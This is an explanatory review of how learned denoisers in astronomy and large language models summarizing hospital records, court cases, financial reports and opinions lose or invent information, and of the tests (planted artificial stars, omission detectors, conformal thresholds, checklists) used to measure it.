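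Noise2Noise needs two exposures of the same field, x₁ = s + n₁ and x₂ = s + n₂, where s is the true signal. It trains a network f to predict x₂ from x₁. If the noise n₂ averages zero and is unrelated to n₁, then

average of (f(x₁) − x₂)² = average of (f(x₁) − s)² + variance of n₂.

The network can't affect the variance of n₂, so learning to predict the noisy exposure also minimizes its error against the true signal, even though training never uses that signal. The ideal output is again the posterior mean, and because most of the sky is blank, the network still makes faint sources look more like blank sky.

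Noise2Void needs only one exposure. It hides some of the pixels, and the network predicts them from their neighbours. If a star's light fell on a single pixel, the neighbours would hold no evidence of it and the best prediction would be blank sky. Blur spreads the light of real stars over several pixels, so the network can use the light in the neighbouring pixels to predict the hidden one.

*Noise2Astro* (Zhang, Nord and colleagues, 2022), an early test on simulated galaxies, found that Noise2Noise kept 98% of the light when the noise came from photon counting and 96% when it was Gaussian. But these galaxies were all large, smooth and similar, and the researchers concluded that such accuracy holds only in limited scenarios. They measured brightness and shape but didn't count lost or invented objects.

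### Faint galaxies at a third of their brightness

The Physics of the Accelerating Universe Survey observes galaxies through 40 narrow colour filters, which each let in little light. *The PAU Survey* (Chen, Eriksen and colleagues, 2026) tested Noise2Void, a learned denoising method, on the survey's images. In simulations, Noise2Void raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio from 8.3 to 38.1 decibels, while the best conventional method reached 29.9. But some faint galaxies lost nearly all their light. In real images through one filter, the measured brightness of galaxies between magnitudes 21.5 and 23 most often fell to about 36% of its original value.

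The researchers traced much of this loss to negative predictions. Their program makes 800 randomly varied predictions for each pixel and averages them, and near a faint galaxy many of the predictions were below zero. They therefore added a final layer that turns a prediction z into

z if z is positive, and 0.1 · (eᶻ − 1) if it is negative,

which is never below −0.1. For example, the predictions 3, 1, −1 and −2 average 0.25 without this layer and 0.96 with it. With the bounded output, the most common brightness ratio for the faint galaxies rose from 0.36 to 0.98.

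This corrected the typical brightness but didn't make the measurements more precise. Two exposures of the same galaxy still differed about as much as before denoising. Chen and colleagues then trained the network further with a flux-aware loss (flux is the amount of light measured from an object):

L = average |flux before − flux after| + average |flux in exposure 1 − flux in exposure 2|.

Suppose a galaxy's flux is 10 in one exposure and 14 in the other.

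| Flux after denoising | Average change from the input | Difference between exposures | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 14 (unchanged) | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 12 and 12 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 and 7 (halved) | 6 | 2 | 8 |

Without the penalty for changing the flux, the network could make the exposures agree simply by dimming everything.

On measurements held out of training, the scatter between exposures fell by 47%, and by more for the faintest galaxies. The median ratio of flux after denoising to flux before was 1.031. But a network could also get good results on both measures by pulling unusual galaxies toward the typical brightness. If the typical flux were 10 and the network halved each galaxy's difference from it, fluxes of 5, 10 and 15 would become 7.5, 10 and 12.5. The median ratio would be 1 and the scatter between exposures would halve, though two of the three fluxes would be wrong. This concern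 applies mainly to faint galaxies, because the ratios for bright ones clustered around 1.

In a further test, denoising biased a colour index that helps separate old, red galaxies from blue ones that are still forming stars. The index is the brightness just above a wavelength of 4,000 ångströms divided by the brightness just below it. Denoising lowered the median index by 6–7% and moved 18% of the galaxies across the dividing line, compared with 5% in a brighter subsample. The researchers attribute the shift to uneven dimming, with flux ratios of about 0.85 in the bluest filters and 0.98 in the reddest. But dimming the blue side should raise the index, so the cause is still unclear.

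The survey measures galaxies at positions already known from other catalogues. The study could therefore detect dimming, but it did not count lost or invented galaxies.

### Sharpened images checked against Hubble

Akhaury, Jablonka and colleagues (2024), in *Ground-based image deconvolution with Swin Transformer UNet*, tested a deconvolution network on galaxies that Hubble had also photographed. They trained it on about 22,000 Hubble images, adding blur and noise until the faintest object was barely visible. A conventional filter first undoes the blur, and the network then removes the noise that this step amplifies.

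The network's images were missing some light. To recover it, the researchers blurred each output again and subtracted it from the original observation. They then added the leftover light back over several rounds, but only where the network's output already contained significant structure. This can brighten a source that the network dimmed, but it can't restore one that the network erased.

They tested the method on images of 84 cluster galaxies from the Very Large Telescope in Chile. A detection program searched the sharpened images and the Hubble images for clumps, such as bright knots of young stars. After a visual check removed cases where the program had overlooked a real Hubble clump, invented clumps amounted to 4.16% of the number in the Hubble images. The sharpened images lacked 3.57% of the Hubble clumps. The program also counted the bright centres of galaxies as clumps. These are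 easy to preserve, so the error rates for small, faint clumps may be higher. Brightness errors were also larger for smaller clumps.

In a larger test, Akhaury and colleagues compared three networks on 2,232 artificially degraded Hubble images, but they counted only invented features, not erased ones. They chart the rate by galaxy size, brightness and training loss without giving percentages. They report that one network, a U-Net, consistently did better when trained on absolute error than on squared error.

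### Detail supplied by the prior

Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues (2025), in *CHEM*, developed a score for hallucination that doesn't depend on a program finding separate objects. It works as follows:

1. Split the network's output and the true image into wavelets, which are small patterns of different sizes and positions.
2. On a separate set of images with known answers, find an interval around each predicted wavelet value that contains the true value 99% of the time.
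3. On new test images, measure how far each true value lies outside its interval, up to a fixed maximum.
4. Average these distances.

Calculating the score requires the true image, so researchers can use it to compare networks on test data but not to check a new observation. The score also doesn't distinguish invented signals from erased ones. If the predicted value is 3 and the interval extends 4.5 either way, true values of 8 and −2 both score 0.5. The score can also miss routine errors, because the intervals are based on the network's own mistakes. If a network regularly dims faint stars, its intervals will widen to include that error.

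On Hubble galaxy images, a U-Net and a much smaller network called Learnlets had similar squared errors, but Learnlets had a much better hallucination score. Training the U-Net beyond a certain point kept reducing its training loss but increased hallucination. Li and colleagues also compared their map with the null-space map used in medical imaging. In one example, the 1% of pixels that each map marked most strongly overlapped by only about 6–10%. That is 5 to 11 times as much as chance would predict, but too little for the maps to be interchangeable.

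*Bayesian Deconvolution of Astronomical Images with Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a way to map the prior's influence without a true image. The researchers trained a diffusion model on simulated galaxies and drew 256 posterior samples for each observation. They then divided the variance of each pixel across these samples by its variance under the prior alone. In the one-number model, this ratio is

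posterior variance / prior variance = 1 / (1 + r),

which is exactly the share of any departure from normal that the posterior mean removes. A ratio near 0 means that the data determine the pixel, and a ratio near 1 means that the prior does.

When the researchers dimmed simulated galaxies from magnitude 18 to 23, the average ratio near the centre rose from 0.011 to 0.069. For one distant real galaxy, much of the map showed strong influence from the prior, and a single sample contained many small features around the galaxy that were absent from Hubble's image. The researchers didn't count lost or invented sources. They treated a close match between the re-blurred output and the observation as evidence that the model invented nothing, but this check is weak for fine detail.

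### From simulated skies to real telescopes

Vaheb, Fabbro and Draper (2026), in *AstroSURE*, counted both missed objects and false detections. Besides Noise2Noise, they tested a method based on Stein's unbiased risk estimator (SURE), which estimates a network's squared error from a single noisy image if the noise variance n is known:

SURE = |y − f(y)|² − m·n + 2n·D.

Here m is the number of pixels, and D adds up how strongly each output pixel responds to its own input pixel. A network that copies its input has D = m, so it scores m·n, which is exactly the noise left in its output. If f multiplies every pixel by a constant, the best constant is r/(1 + r), the same shrinkage as before.

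On simulated images, with false detections limited to 1%, a detection program found 30% of the objects before denoising. After denoising, it found up to 63% with Noise2Noise and 57% with SURE, but only 28% with Noise2Self, which hides pixels much as Noise2Void does. The gains are consistent with the limit on what processing can add, because the program looks for pixels above a threshold and leaves some of the evidence unused.

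The researchers then took a network trained on simulated space-telescope images and used SURE to adapt it to real images from Hubble and the ground-based Canada-France-Hawaii Telescope.

| Telescope | Objects found, raw | Objects found, denoised | False share of detections, raw | False share of detections, denoised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubble | 31.1% | 35.7% | 66.8% | 65.5% |
| Canada-France-Hawaii | 20.3% | 20.8% | 44.7% | 46.2% |

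The improvement was modest for Hubble and almost absent for the ground-based telescope, whose images have atmospheric blur and a brighter sky. Vaheb and colleagues recommend starting from a network trained on similar observations.

### Planting artificial stars

In the standard test, astronomers add artificial sources with the telescope's blur to real images, run their usual software and look for a detection close to each added source. Completeness is the share of sources recovered at each magnitude. For example, *Tracing the Luminosity Evolution of Globular Cluster Systems with JWST* (2026) describes a test with 9,000 artificial stars, added 300 at a time. The researchers calculated completeness by local background as well as by magnitude, because the glow of a bright galaxy can hide a star that would be visible elsewhere.

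The same method works for brief events such as stellar explosions. Astronomers find these by subtracting an earlier image of the same field from a new one, which leaves whatever has changed. *The Vera C. Rubin Observatory Data Preview 1* (2026) reports a test with artificial events planted in galaxies and in empty sky before the subtraction. The software found more than 95% of those with a signal-to-noise ratio above 6.

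*JAISP* (2026) applies the test to a learned detector that combines images from the Rubin Observatory and the Euclid space telescope. When researchers planted compact galaxies in all filters, the detector found half of them at magnitude 25.2. When they planted the galaxies only in Euclid's visible-light image, it found half at magnitude 24.7, which is brighter. An object that shows up in only one filter therefore has to be about 1.6 times as bright to be detected as often. In a control run, the detector recovered none of 450 sources by chance.

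These completeness figures cover only lost sources, so astronomers also calculate purity, the share of detections that are real. Guo and colleagues measured both for ASTERIS, a network that extends Noise2Noise to sets of eight exposures, by adding 50,000 artificial stars to real JWST images. ASTERIS reached 90% completeness for stars one magnitude fainter than ordinary stacking of the exposures did, while a standard Noise2Noise network gained only 0.1 magnitude. ASTERIS also improved purity. Letting pixels that stand out by more than 3 standard deviations bypass the network protects strong evidence, much as selective anchoring does.

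The researchers also compared results from eight real exposures with a much deeper stack of 168 exposures, which happened to show 168 sources. ASTERIS recovered 93 of these sources from the eight exposures, and ordinary stacking recovered 50. Most of the 75 that ASTERIS missed were probably too faint in the eight exposures to begin with, rather than erased by the network. A source that stands out by 5 standard deviations in the deep stack stands out by only about 1.1 in eight exposures. The JWST-trained network produced some false sources when applied to images from the ground-based Subaru telescope, so the researchers trained a separate network for those images.

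Researchers also used ASTERIS to search for a rare type of object, galaxies from the first several hundred million years of the universe. They found 162 candidates in one field, about three times as many as earlier searches had found, and three quarters of them are new. They also recovered every galaxy in the field whose distance had already been confirmed by spectra.

Erasure could cause false discoveries in searches for very distant galaxies. Hydrogen absorbs the short-wavelength light of these galaxies, so astronomers look for objects that are visible in long-wavelength filters but missing from shorter ones. If a denoiser erased the faint short-wavelength light of a nearer galaxy, that galaxy could pass for a very distant one. In one published example, ASTERIS instead brought out faint short-wavelength light in a supposedly very distant galaxy, which turned out to be much nearer. Researchers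 could test for this error directly by adding artificial nearby galaxies to images and counting how many pass for distant ones after denoising.

### Measuring from the raw image

Many astronomers avoid taking precise measurements from restored images. Chen and colleagues explain that the assumptions behind a restoration can bias the result, so researchers often fit a model of the galaxy and the blur directly to the noisy pixels. The fit also involves assumptions, but researchers choose them to suit the quantity they want to measure, and the noise in the raw data is easier to describe.

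Bias matters more in large surveys because averaging doesn't remove it. If each of 10,000 galaxies has a random brightness error of 30%, the error of their average is 0.3%, but if a denoiser dims them all by 5%, the average is still 5% too low. Vaheb and colleagues write that astronomers usually prefer raw frames for subtle analysis, and they don't claim their denoised images are suitable for precise brightness measurements.

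Astronomers can still use a restored image to find objects, then measure them in the raw exposures. Guo and colleagues instead measured the brightness of their distant galaxies in the denoised images, after tests with artificial stars had shown no systematic bias. Even when astronomers use the restored image only for searching, they can miss sources that the network has removed. To estimate how many sources are lost this way, they have to add artificial ones to the raw exposures before the network processes them.

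## Summaries of hospital records

A doctor who reads an AI-written summary of a hospital stay has no list of the facts it should include, unlike astronomers, who can test their software on artificial stars they have added to an image. In the main studies, doctors who checked these summaries found more omissions than invented facts. The results don't show whether the omitted facts were mostly unusual ones.

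### From hundreds of notes to one page

A large language model (LLM) writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To summarize a hospital stay, a program joins the patient's notes into one long text and adds an instruction, such as "Write a discharge summary." At each step, the model estimates the probability of every possible next token, given the notes, the instruction and the summary so far.

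A summary can omit a fact because the model never received the note containing it, just as an image can lack a signal that the scanner never measured. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool limited to 8,192 tokens, roughly 6,000 words, for the notes and the summary together. One physician complained that it could take in only two notes. Newer models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens, so this problem matters less than it did.

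A model can also drop a fact while writing the summary, because developers often set it to choose the most probable token at each step. If doctors would mention a certain kind of fact in only 30% of comparable summaries, a model set this way may never mention it, just as the most probable image can show no tumour. This is a simplification, since a fact can come up at several points in a summary.

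Inventions are easier to check than omissions because each one is a claim that a reviewer can look up. In one set of hospital records used in *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a stay produced 24.5 notes and 359 sentences on average, and the AI summary had about 36 sentences. A reviewer can find inventions by checking each summary sentence against the notes, but to find omissions, the reviewer has to read all 359 sentences, decide which ones matter, and search the summary for each.

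### What doctors found missing

In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 summarize 100 emergency visits, each from a single doctor's note of about 800 words. Two emergency doctors compared every summary with its note and found omissions in 47% of the summaries, hallucinations in 42% and other inaccuracies in 10%. Many of the 48 hallucinations were fairly harmless. In 15, GPT-4 filled in words that the hospital had blacked out for privacy, and in 24 it added follow-up appointments or advice that the note didn't mention.

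A senior physician rated how much harm each error could do, from 0 (none) to 7 (death). Omissions averaged 0.67 and hallucinations 0.42. Two omissions scored 4, for potential permanent harm. One summary left out that staff had called the stroke team, and the other left out a patient's eye pressure reading. The worst error was a hallucination that scored 6, in which GPT-4 attributed a migraine patient's symptoms to a stroke.

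Kahl and colleagues asked ten physicians to try a summarizing tool built into their hospital's record system. The physicians commented on 147 summaries. Reviewers who sorted the comments counted 71 instances of praise, 46 reports of missing information and 5 of hallucinations. For example, one summary omitted that a patient was having tests for a kidney transplant, though this was recorded in one of the summarized notes.

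These are counts of comments, not errors, and the study had no severity scale. The physicians wrote down what they noticed, and omissions are easy to overlook, so 46 is probably too low. Both studies also used 2023 versions of GPT-4, so their rates don't describe current models.

Some omissions are desirable. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, raters noted that summaries of calls about heart-attack patients left out some test results, history and examination findings. They also often praised the summaries for filtering out unimportant parts of the conversation.

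### Were the missing facts the unusual ones?

The 64 omissions that Williams and colleagues list include unusual facts, such as a report of a suspicious injury and a concern about a Tylenol overdose. They also include ordinary facts, such as the absence of fever or a negative blood test for heart damage. GPT-4 omitted 13 abnormal examination findings and 5 normal ones, which might suggest that it tends to drop abnormal findings.

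But the study didn't count how many findings of each kind the summaries kept. If the notes contained 130 relevant abnormal findings and 50 relevant normal ones, GPT-4 would have lost 10% of both. The reviewers' checklist also specifically included abnormal examination findings, so reviewers were more likely to notice when one was missing. Abnormal findings also aren't necessarily rare.

Much of the loss could come simply from shortening. Bedi and colleagues had GPT-5 label which source sentences were important and whether an AI summary covered them. The share of important sentences missing was far higher where the summary had to be much shorter than the source:

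| Source | Average sentences | Source length divided by summary length | Important sentences missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings from chest X-rays | 8 | 1.6 | 9% |
| Doctor–patient conversations | 52 | 1.8 | 11% |
| Hospital records, public data | 115 | 6.7 | 49% |
| Biomedical articles | 169 | 12.9 | 44% |
| Hospital records, private data | 359 | 10.0 | 61% |

Two clinicians who labelled 16 of the public hospital records each judged about 45% of the important sentences to be missing from the summaries. Some loss was almost inevitable, because about a third of the source sentences counted as important but the summaries had only one sentence for every seven in the source.

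Length doesn't fully explain the omissions, though. Williams and colleagues also tested an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo. Its summaries were 57% longer than GPT-4's, yet 50% of them had omissions. If models left facts out only to save space, they should also drop minor ones first. But *A pilot feasibility study comparing large language models in extracting key information* tested older models on intensive-care records, and reviewers complained of generic statements and of summaries that mentioned minor treatments but left out major ones. A tendency to write typical summaries could cause this, but so could poor judgement about what matters.

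The clearest sign of such a pull is a single comment in the study by Kahl and colleagues, which is too little to establish a tendency. A physician reported that a heart specialist's note described a narrowed valve as "severe" and the summary called it "moderate", though the paper's discussion reverses the two words. If the physician's version is right, the summary weakened an extreme finding, much as shrinkage dims a tumour in an image.

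Some evidence also suggests that models have no general tendency to drop alarming facts. *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk* describes summaries of interviews with people who might be developing psychosis. Experts found moderate omissions in only 0.8% of the reports they checked, and none of these reports left out a safety concern. Each report covered one group of symptoms, which probably made the task easier. In 2.7% of the reports, the model added details that affected the scoring. Typically it wrote that symptoms were distressing or disrupted daily life, which the scoring guidance mentioned but the patient had not. Telling a model what to look for may therefore prevent omissions but also encourage it to add typical details.

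A planted-anomaly test could separate the two explanations. Researchers could take a record that mentions a penicillin allergy and make a copy that changes the allergy to a rarely used antibiotic, one equally important for this patient. They would then generate many summaries of each version, all the same length. If 80% of the original's summaries mentioned the allergy but only 60% of the copy's did, the difference would come from rarity, because the allergy's position and importance and the summary length were the same.

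### Learning importance from past summaries

Finding an omission requires two judgements: whether a fact belongs in the summary (salience) and whether the summary contains it (coverage). Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, taught a program to judge salience from summaries that doctors had written before LLMs were common. They used 5,000 hospital stays with 2.9 million sentences of notes. The method works as follows:

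1. GPT-5-mini compares each sentence in the notes with the doctor's summary of the stay. It labels 5.9% of the sentences as directly included, 30.5% as indirectly related and the rest as unrelated.
2. A smaller network learns to predict from a sentence's wording, its place in the record and the sentences around it whether a doctor's summary would reflect it.
3. For a new patient, this network ranks all the sentences in the notes, and the program keeps the top 100 after removing duplicates.
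4. An LLM checks whether the AI-written summary covers each of the 100.
5. The program shows the uncovered sentences to a doctor as possible omissions, with the highest-ranked first.

In a test on 25 hospital stays, summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to cover 624 of the 2,500 top-ranked sentences. For each summary, two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates and ten from a method that used an LLM to judge salience as well as coverage. They didn't know which method had produced which candidates.

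| | OmitEHR | All-LLM method |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions per summary confirmed by at least one clinician | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| Omissions per summary confirmed by both | 2.84 | 0.68 |
| Summaries with at least one omission confirmed by both | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

OmitEHR also cost about one-sixth as much to run, because the LLM reads only 100 sentences however long the record is. At least one clinician confirmed the top-ranked candidate in 48% of cases for OmitEHR and 52% for the all-LLM method, so OmitEHR's advantage appeared only further down the list.

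The clinicians often disagreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.43 on OmitEHR's candidates and 0.18 on the others. Each candidate came with an AI-written explanation of its context, which may have influenced the clinicians' judgments. The researchers included no sentences that were known not to be omissions, so they couldn't tell how readily the clinicians confirmed false candidates.

The most important gap is that the study measured how many of the candidates were real omissions, but not recall, the share of real omissions that the program found. Measuring recall would have required clinicians to read entire records of about 580 sentences each. The program can flag only sentences in the top 100, which contained on average 52% of the sentences that GPT-5-mini had labelled as directly or indirectly reflected in the doctor's summary. This is partly because an average record had about 220 such sentences,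 more than the top 100 could hold. When the researchers trained and tested the network only on directly included sentences, the top 100 contained 78.5% of them.

### Whether habit can recognize a rare fact

OmitEHR learns what doctors usually write down, so it may miss facts they rarely encounter, though some rare facts should still rank high. The network was pretrained on a large amount of biomedical and clinical text, so it may recognize a disease that never appears in the records it was later trained on. It also uses the note type and section, so a rare diagnosis in a doctor's final assessment could score well simply because most sentences there matter.

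The network would have fewer clues that a rare fact in a routine nursing note is important. Suppose a dangerous drug reaction occurs in one stay in 500 and is recorded in one sentence each time. The 3,500 stays used for training would contain about seven such sentences among 2 million. If doctors had left the reaction out of three of the seven summaries, those three would train the network to treat it as unimportant. The labelling instructions state that an important fact can get the lowest label if nothing in the doctor's summary depends on it. The training also gives no extra weight to facts that would be dangerous to omit. Lin and colleagues don't break down their results by how rare the facts were, so the size of this problem is unknown.

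*Extrinsically-Focused Evaluation of Omissions in Medical Summarization* (2023) introduces MED-OMIT, a method that lists the facts in a conversation between doctor and patient and finds those missing from the summary. It then weights each missing fact by its effect on a simulated list of possible diagnoses. A rare symptom that points to a different disease would get a high weight even if doctors seldom write it down. But an allergy might get a low weight, because it can change the treatment without changing the diagnosis. The simulation may also underrate rare diseases.

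### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Any program that scores sentences needs a threshold for deciding which ones to keep or flag. Conformal calibration sets it using examples with known answers, in a way that limits the error rate on new cases. Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, applied it to summaries that consist of sentences copied from the source:

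1. Collect 100 documents in which someone has marked the important sentences.
2. Have a program score every sentence for importance.
3. For each document, find the highest threshold that would still keep all its important sentences.
4. Sort these 100 thresholds and use the tenth lowest for new documents.

If a new document comes from the same mix as the other 100, its highest safe threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the 101 places in the sorted list. The chance that it falls below the tenth is 10/101, or 9.9%. At least 90% of new summaries will therefore keep every important sentence, however poor the scores are. But if the scores are poor, the threshold must be so low that the summary is hardly shorter than the source. Users can also accept a summary that keeps, say, 80% of the important sentences. Even when 20% of summaries were allowed to miss that standard, one of the better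 scoring models could remove only 14% of the sentences from doctor–patient conversations, where most sentences counted as important.

CARE, the system that Bedi and colleagues developed, leaves the AI summary as it is and flags source sentences that may be missing from it. An LLM scores each source sentence for importance and for how likely it is to be absent from the summary, and the program flags it if both scores are high enough. For each document, the loss is

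number of true omissions not flagged / number of true omissions,

or zero if there are none. The researchers tested 441 pairs of thresholds in a fixed order, starting with those that flag the most. They stopped at the first pair for which the calibration documents couldn't show, with 95% confidence, that the average loss was at most 15%. Of the pairs that had passed, they used the one with the fewest flags.

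The two thresholds had to be calibrated together. Joint calibration gave an average loss of 2–10% on new documents, but the loss rose to between 19% and 50% when the researchers calibrated only the importance threshold and set the coverage threshold arbitrarily. To keep the loss low on the private hospital records, CARE had to flag 236 of 359 sentences, so a doctor would still have to read about two thirds of the record.

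Three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, tried an earlier version in 75 reviews. They found 50.4% of the omissions without flags and 60.3% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Together, the clinicians and the flags caught 79.0%. Reviews with flags took no longer. But the clinicians' edits reduced omissions by about 12 percentage points with or without flags, according to an automated check, so there is no sign that the flags made the final summaries more complete.

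### A rare fact inside a safe average

A limit on the average loss doesn't protect every kind of fact. Suppose each record has 20 omissions, of which 19 are routine and one is rare and dangerous. A program that flags all the routine ones and never the dangerous one has a loss of 1/20, or 5%, on every record, which is well within the 15% target. Bedi and colleagues report that CARE left at least one omission unflagged in 56–94% of the long documents, depending on the data set. They don't say whether those omissions were rare or serious.

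The average can also hide total failures. On the doctor–patient conversations, the mean loss was 5.7% and most documents had no loss, but in the worst 1% CARE flagged none of the omissions. These conversations often contain only one or two omissions, so missing one can mean a 100% loss.

The guarantee also depends on the labels. GPT-5 used one human-written summary per document to help decide which sentences were important, so a fact that the human writer left out might not count as an omission. When the researchers rescored a small sample of the conversations using labels from two clinicians, the average loss was 6.7% with one clinician's labels and 21.0% with the other's.

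Bedi and colleagues point out that the loss could give more weight to serious omissions. They didn't do this because their data had no clinically tested weights. Developers could also set a separate limit for a particular kind of fact, but for rare facts this takes a great deal of data. A fact that occurs in one record in 1,000 has a 70% chance of being absent from all 350 calibration documents. Even if the program never missed the fact, showing with 95% confidence that it misses at most 15% of cases would take n records that contain it, where

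0.85ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

The smallest such n is 19, which requires labelling about 19,000 ordinary records. Developers could reach 19 sooner by adding the fact to existing records, as astronomers add artificial stars to images, but the guarantee would then apply to the added facts and not necessarily to real ones.

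## Summaries of court cases, financial documents and opinions

Legal experts have already listed the facts that a summary of a court case should contain. Researchers can therefore count omissions without first choosing the facts themselves, as they must for hospital records. *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) used this list to test 12 language models on 100 American civil rights lawsuits. The models omitted facts more often than they invented them, and they did worst on items that few of the cases contained, such as settlements. In other studies, summaries of financial reports and scientific papers left out caveats, and summaries that combined many opinions left out minority views.

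### A checklist for lawsuits

The checklist has 26 items, including the filing date, the parties, the court's rulings and the terms of any settlement. An expert had already written a summary of each case, a task that takes one to four hours. For each item, a language model extracts the relevant facts from the expert's summary and the AI summary and compares them. If the expert mentions two settlement terms and the AI summary contains one of them, its recall for that item is 50%. Precision is the share of facts in the AI summary that the expert also included.

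The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a recall of 55.3% and a precision of 66.6%, even though its instructions contained the checklist. Precision was at least 10 points higher than recall for ten of the twelve models. The scoring understates the models' accuracy, because a true fact counts against a model if the expert left it out. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini scored 0.97 for the filing date. The five best models scored below 0.2 for related cases, settlements and the monitoring of court orders. Whenever an expert mentioned a settlement's terms, its duration or disputes over it, Gemini's summary left out at least some of that information. But this result comes from a small sample, since only 8 of the 100 cases had settlement terms.

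A learned prior against settlements probably doesn't explain these omissions, since many civil lawsuits end in settlement. Settlements were rare in this test because many of the cases were recent and still open. The records also mention a settlement only briefly, usually near the end, whereas the parties' names recur throughout. The longest records exceeded some models' input limits, so the researchers cut off the end of each document, but Gemini could fit the full text.

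### Reading the record in chunks

Dou and colleagues then had small open models read each record in chunks of 16,000 tokens. The models looked for one checklist item at a time and updated their findings after each chunk. Average recall was 28.2 points higher than in the summaries by the five best models. The gain was 45.9 points for related cases and 36.6 for settlements, but only 13.9 for basic facts such as the filing date. The records therefore contained many of the facts missing from the summaries, and even small models could find them when searching for one item at a time.

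The summarizing models may have missed the facts in a long record, or they may have found them and left them out to save space. Chunked reading doesn't show which, because it both split the record into shorter pieces and produced a list of findings that didn't need to be brief. On the longest cases, most of the leading commercial models wrote 500–800 words, while the experts wrote about 1,200. Researchers could separate the two causes by giving a model the finished list and asking for an 800-word summary. If the summary still omitted the settlement terms, the problem would be in how the model selects facts rather than in how it finds them.

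Chunked reading also reports things that the case doesn't contain, because a wrong entry from an early chunk tends to stay on the list. The method's best combined score for precision and recall was 38.8, compared with 46.9 for a larger model that read the whole record at once and answered a separate question about each item. Dou and colleagues also built a program that searches and skims the documents. It scored 43.5 and processed 36% fewer tokens than the whole-record method.

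A checklist can only help preserve the facts it lists. In this study, 78% of the experts' summaries also contained facts outside the 26 items, with an average of 6.8 such facts. Lin and colleagues' clinical omission detector doesn't need a fixed list, but it depends on what doctors usually write down.

### Omissions at equal length

Elaraby and Litman (2025), in *ARC*, asked eight open models to summarize 1,049 Canadian legal opinions at the same length as the human-written summaries, to reduce the effect of length. A program split the arguments that each human summary included into single facts, and a language model judged whether each fact was present, missing or wrong in the AI summary. In a sample of 100 opinions, 36–56% of the facts were missing, depending on the model, and 2–5% were wrong.

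The human summaries scored about 98%, but they had an advantage because the facts came from them. Another lawyer might have chosen different arguments. In a second test, on 40 scientific articles, people had rated the importance of each sentence separately. The human summaries scored 84% on that test and the best model 80%. Some of the gap on legal opinions may reflect reasonable disagreement about what matters. The legal task was also harder, since arguments made up less than 8% of the text, compared with 74% of the scientific articles.

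The models drew mainly on the beginning and end of each document, and their summaries of legal opinions tended to cover less when the important arguments came later. They also preserved the court's conclusions better than the issues and reasons behind them. A model could therefore omit an unusual fact because it appears in the middle of a long opinion, even if the model has no bias against unusual facts.

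### Headlines without their caveats

In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how omissions affect decisions. They used 297 transcripts of investor calls and the management discussion from 300 quarterly reports by large American companies. One language model condensed each document to about 4% of its length. Another read either the original or the summary and judged the company's outlook as negative, neutral or positive.

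The judging model changed its decision 7.0% of the time when it read the same report again, and 31.5% of the time when it read a summary by GPT-5.4-mini instead. For the calls, these rates were 5.7% and 24.9%.

The summaries of the reports left out much of the context that readers need to interpret the main results. For example, "sales rose 12%" is a headline fact, and "mostly because of a one-off order" is context. Context made up 25% of the facts in the reports but only 9% of those in the summaries. If the model had cut only routine text, the share of context would have risen.

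To test whether this loss mattered, the researchers added the missing context back to summaries that had changed the decision. This restored the original decision in 37% of cases. Adding the same number of routine or random facts did so in only 16–19%, so the extra length alone doesn't explain the effect. The difference was smaller for the calls, where the summaries had kept more of the context.

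Lee and colleagues reduced the share of changed decisions from 31.5% to 21.2% for reports and from 24.9% to 22.1% for calls by telling the model to keep the comparisons and caveats for each point. The summaries were still about 4% as long as the originals. In a more elaborate method, two models wrote summaries and a program checked their disagreements against the source before choosing one. This reduced the rates to 19.5% for reports and 19.9% for calls. No human investors took part, and a changed decision is not necessarily worse.

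Summaries of research can also lose qualifications. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 AI summaries with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion: dropping numbers or words such as "many", changing a result from past to present tense, and turning a finding into a recommendation. For example, "the drug reduced pain in 40 of 60 participants" might become "the drug reduces pain".

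For full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in summaries by human experts. Asking for accuracy didn't help. ChatGPT-4o gave 65% of its summaries of medical abstracts a broad conclusion after a simple request and 80% after an instruction to avoid inaccuracies, compared with 20% of the original abstracts. Claude models broadened conclusions least. The test counts any change of tense as an error, though such changes are often harmless. It doesn't count the omission of specific exceptions, such as a group of patients whom a drug harmed.

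The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower when the researchers set models to choose the most probable word every time than when they allowed some randomness. This complicates the earlier comparison between summaries and most probable images, because the most probable wording of a summary can evidently be the source's own careful wording.

### Ninety-five satisfied users and five fires

A summary of many opinions can make the majority look larger than it is. If 95% of reviewers like a product and every sentence of the summary expresses the most common view, the summary will contain only praise. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, propose a measure of this gap. Let p(v) be the share of the source text that expresses view v, and q(v) its share of the summary. With r different views,

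gap = (1/r) · sum over all views of max(0, p(v) − q(v)).

Only views that receive too little space add to the gap. The researchers also call a summary unfair if any view's share of the summary is less than 80% of its share of the source.

Suppose 100 people write equally long reviews of a phone charger. Ninety-five are satisfied and five report that it caught fire. The table shows three possible 100-word summaries.

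| Summary | Words about fire | Gap | Unfair by the 80% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise only | 0 | 2.5% | yes |
| Praise with a brief warning | 4 | 0.5% | no |
| Half praise, half warning | 50 | 22.5% | yes |

The gap is nine times as large for the summary that warns buyers at length about fire as for the one that doesn't mention it. Proportional coverage makes sense if readers want to know how popular a product is, but the importance of a fire hazard depends on the harm it can do.

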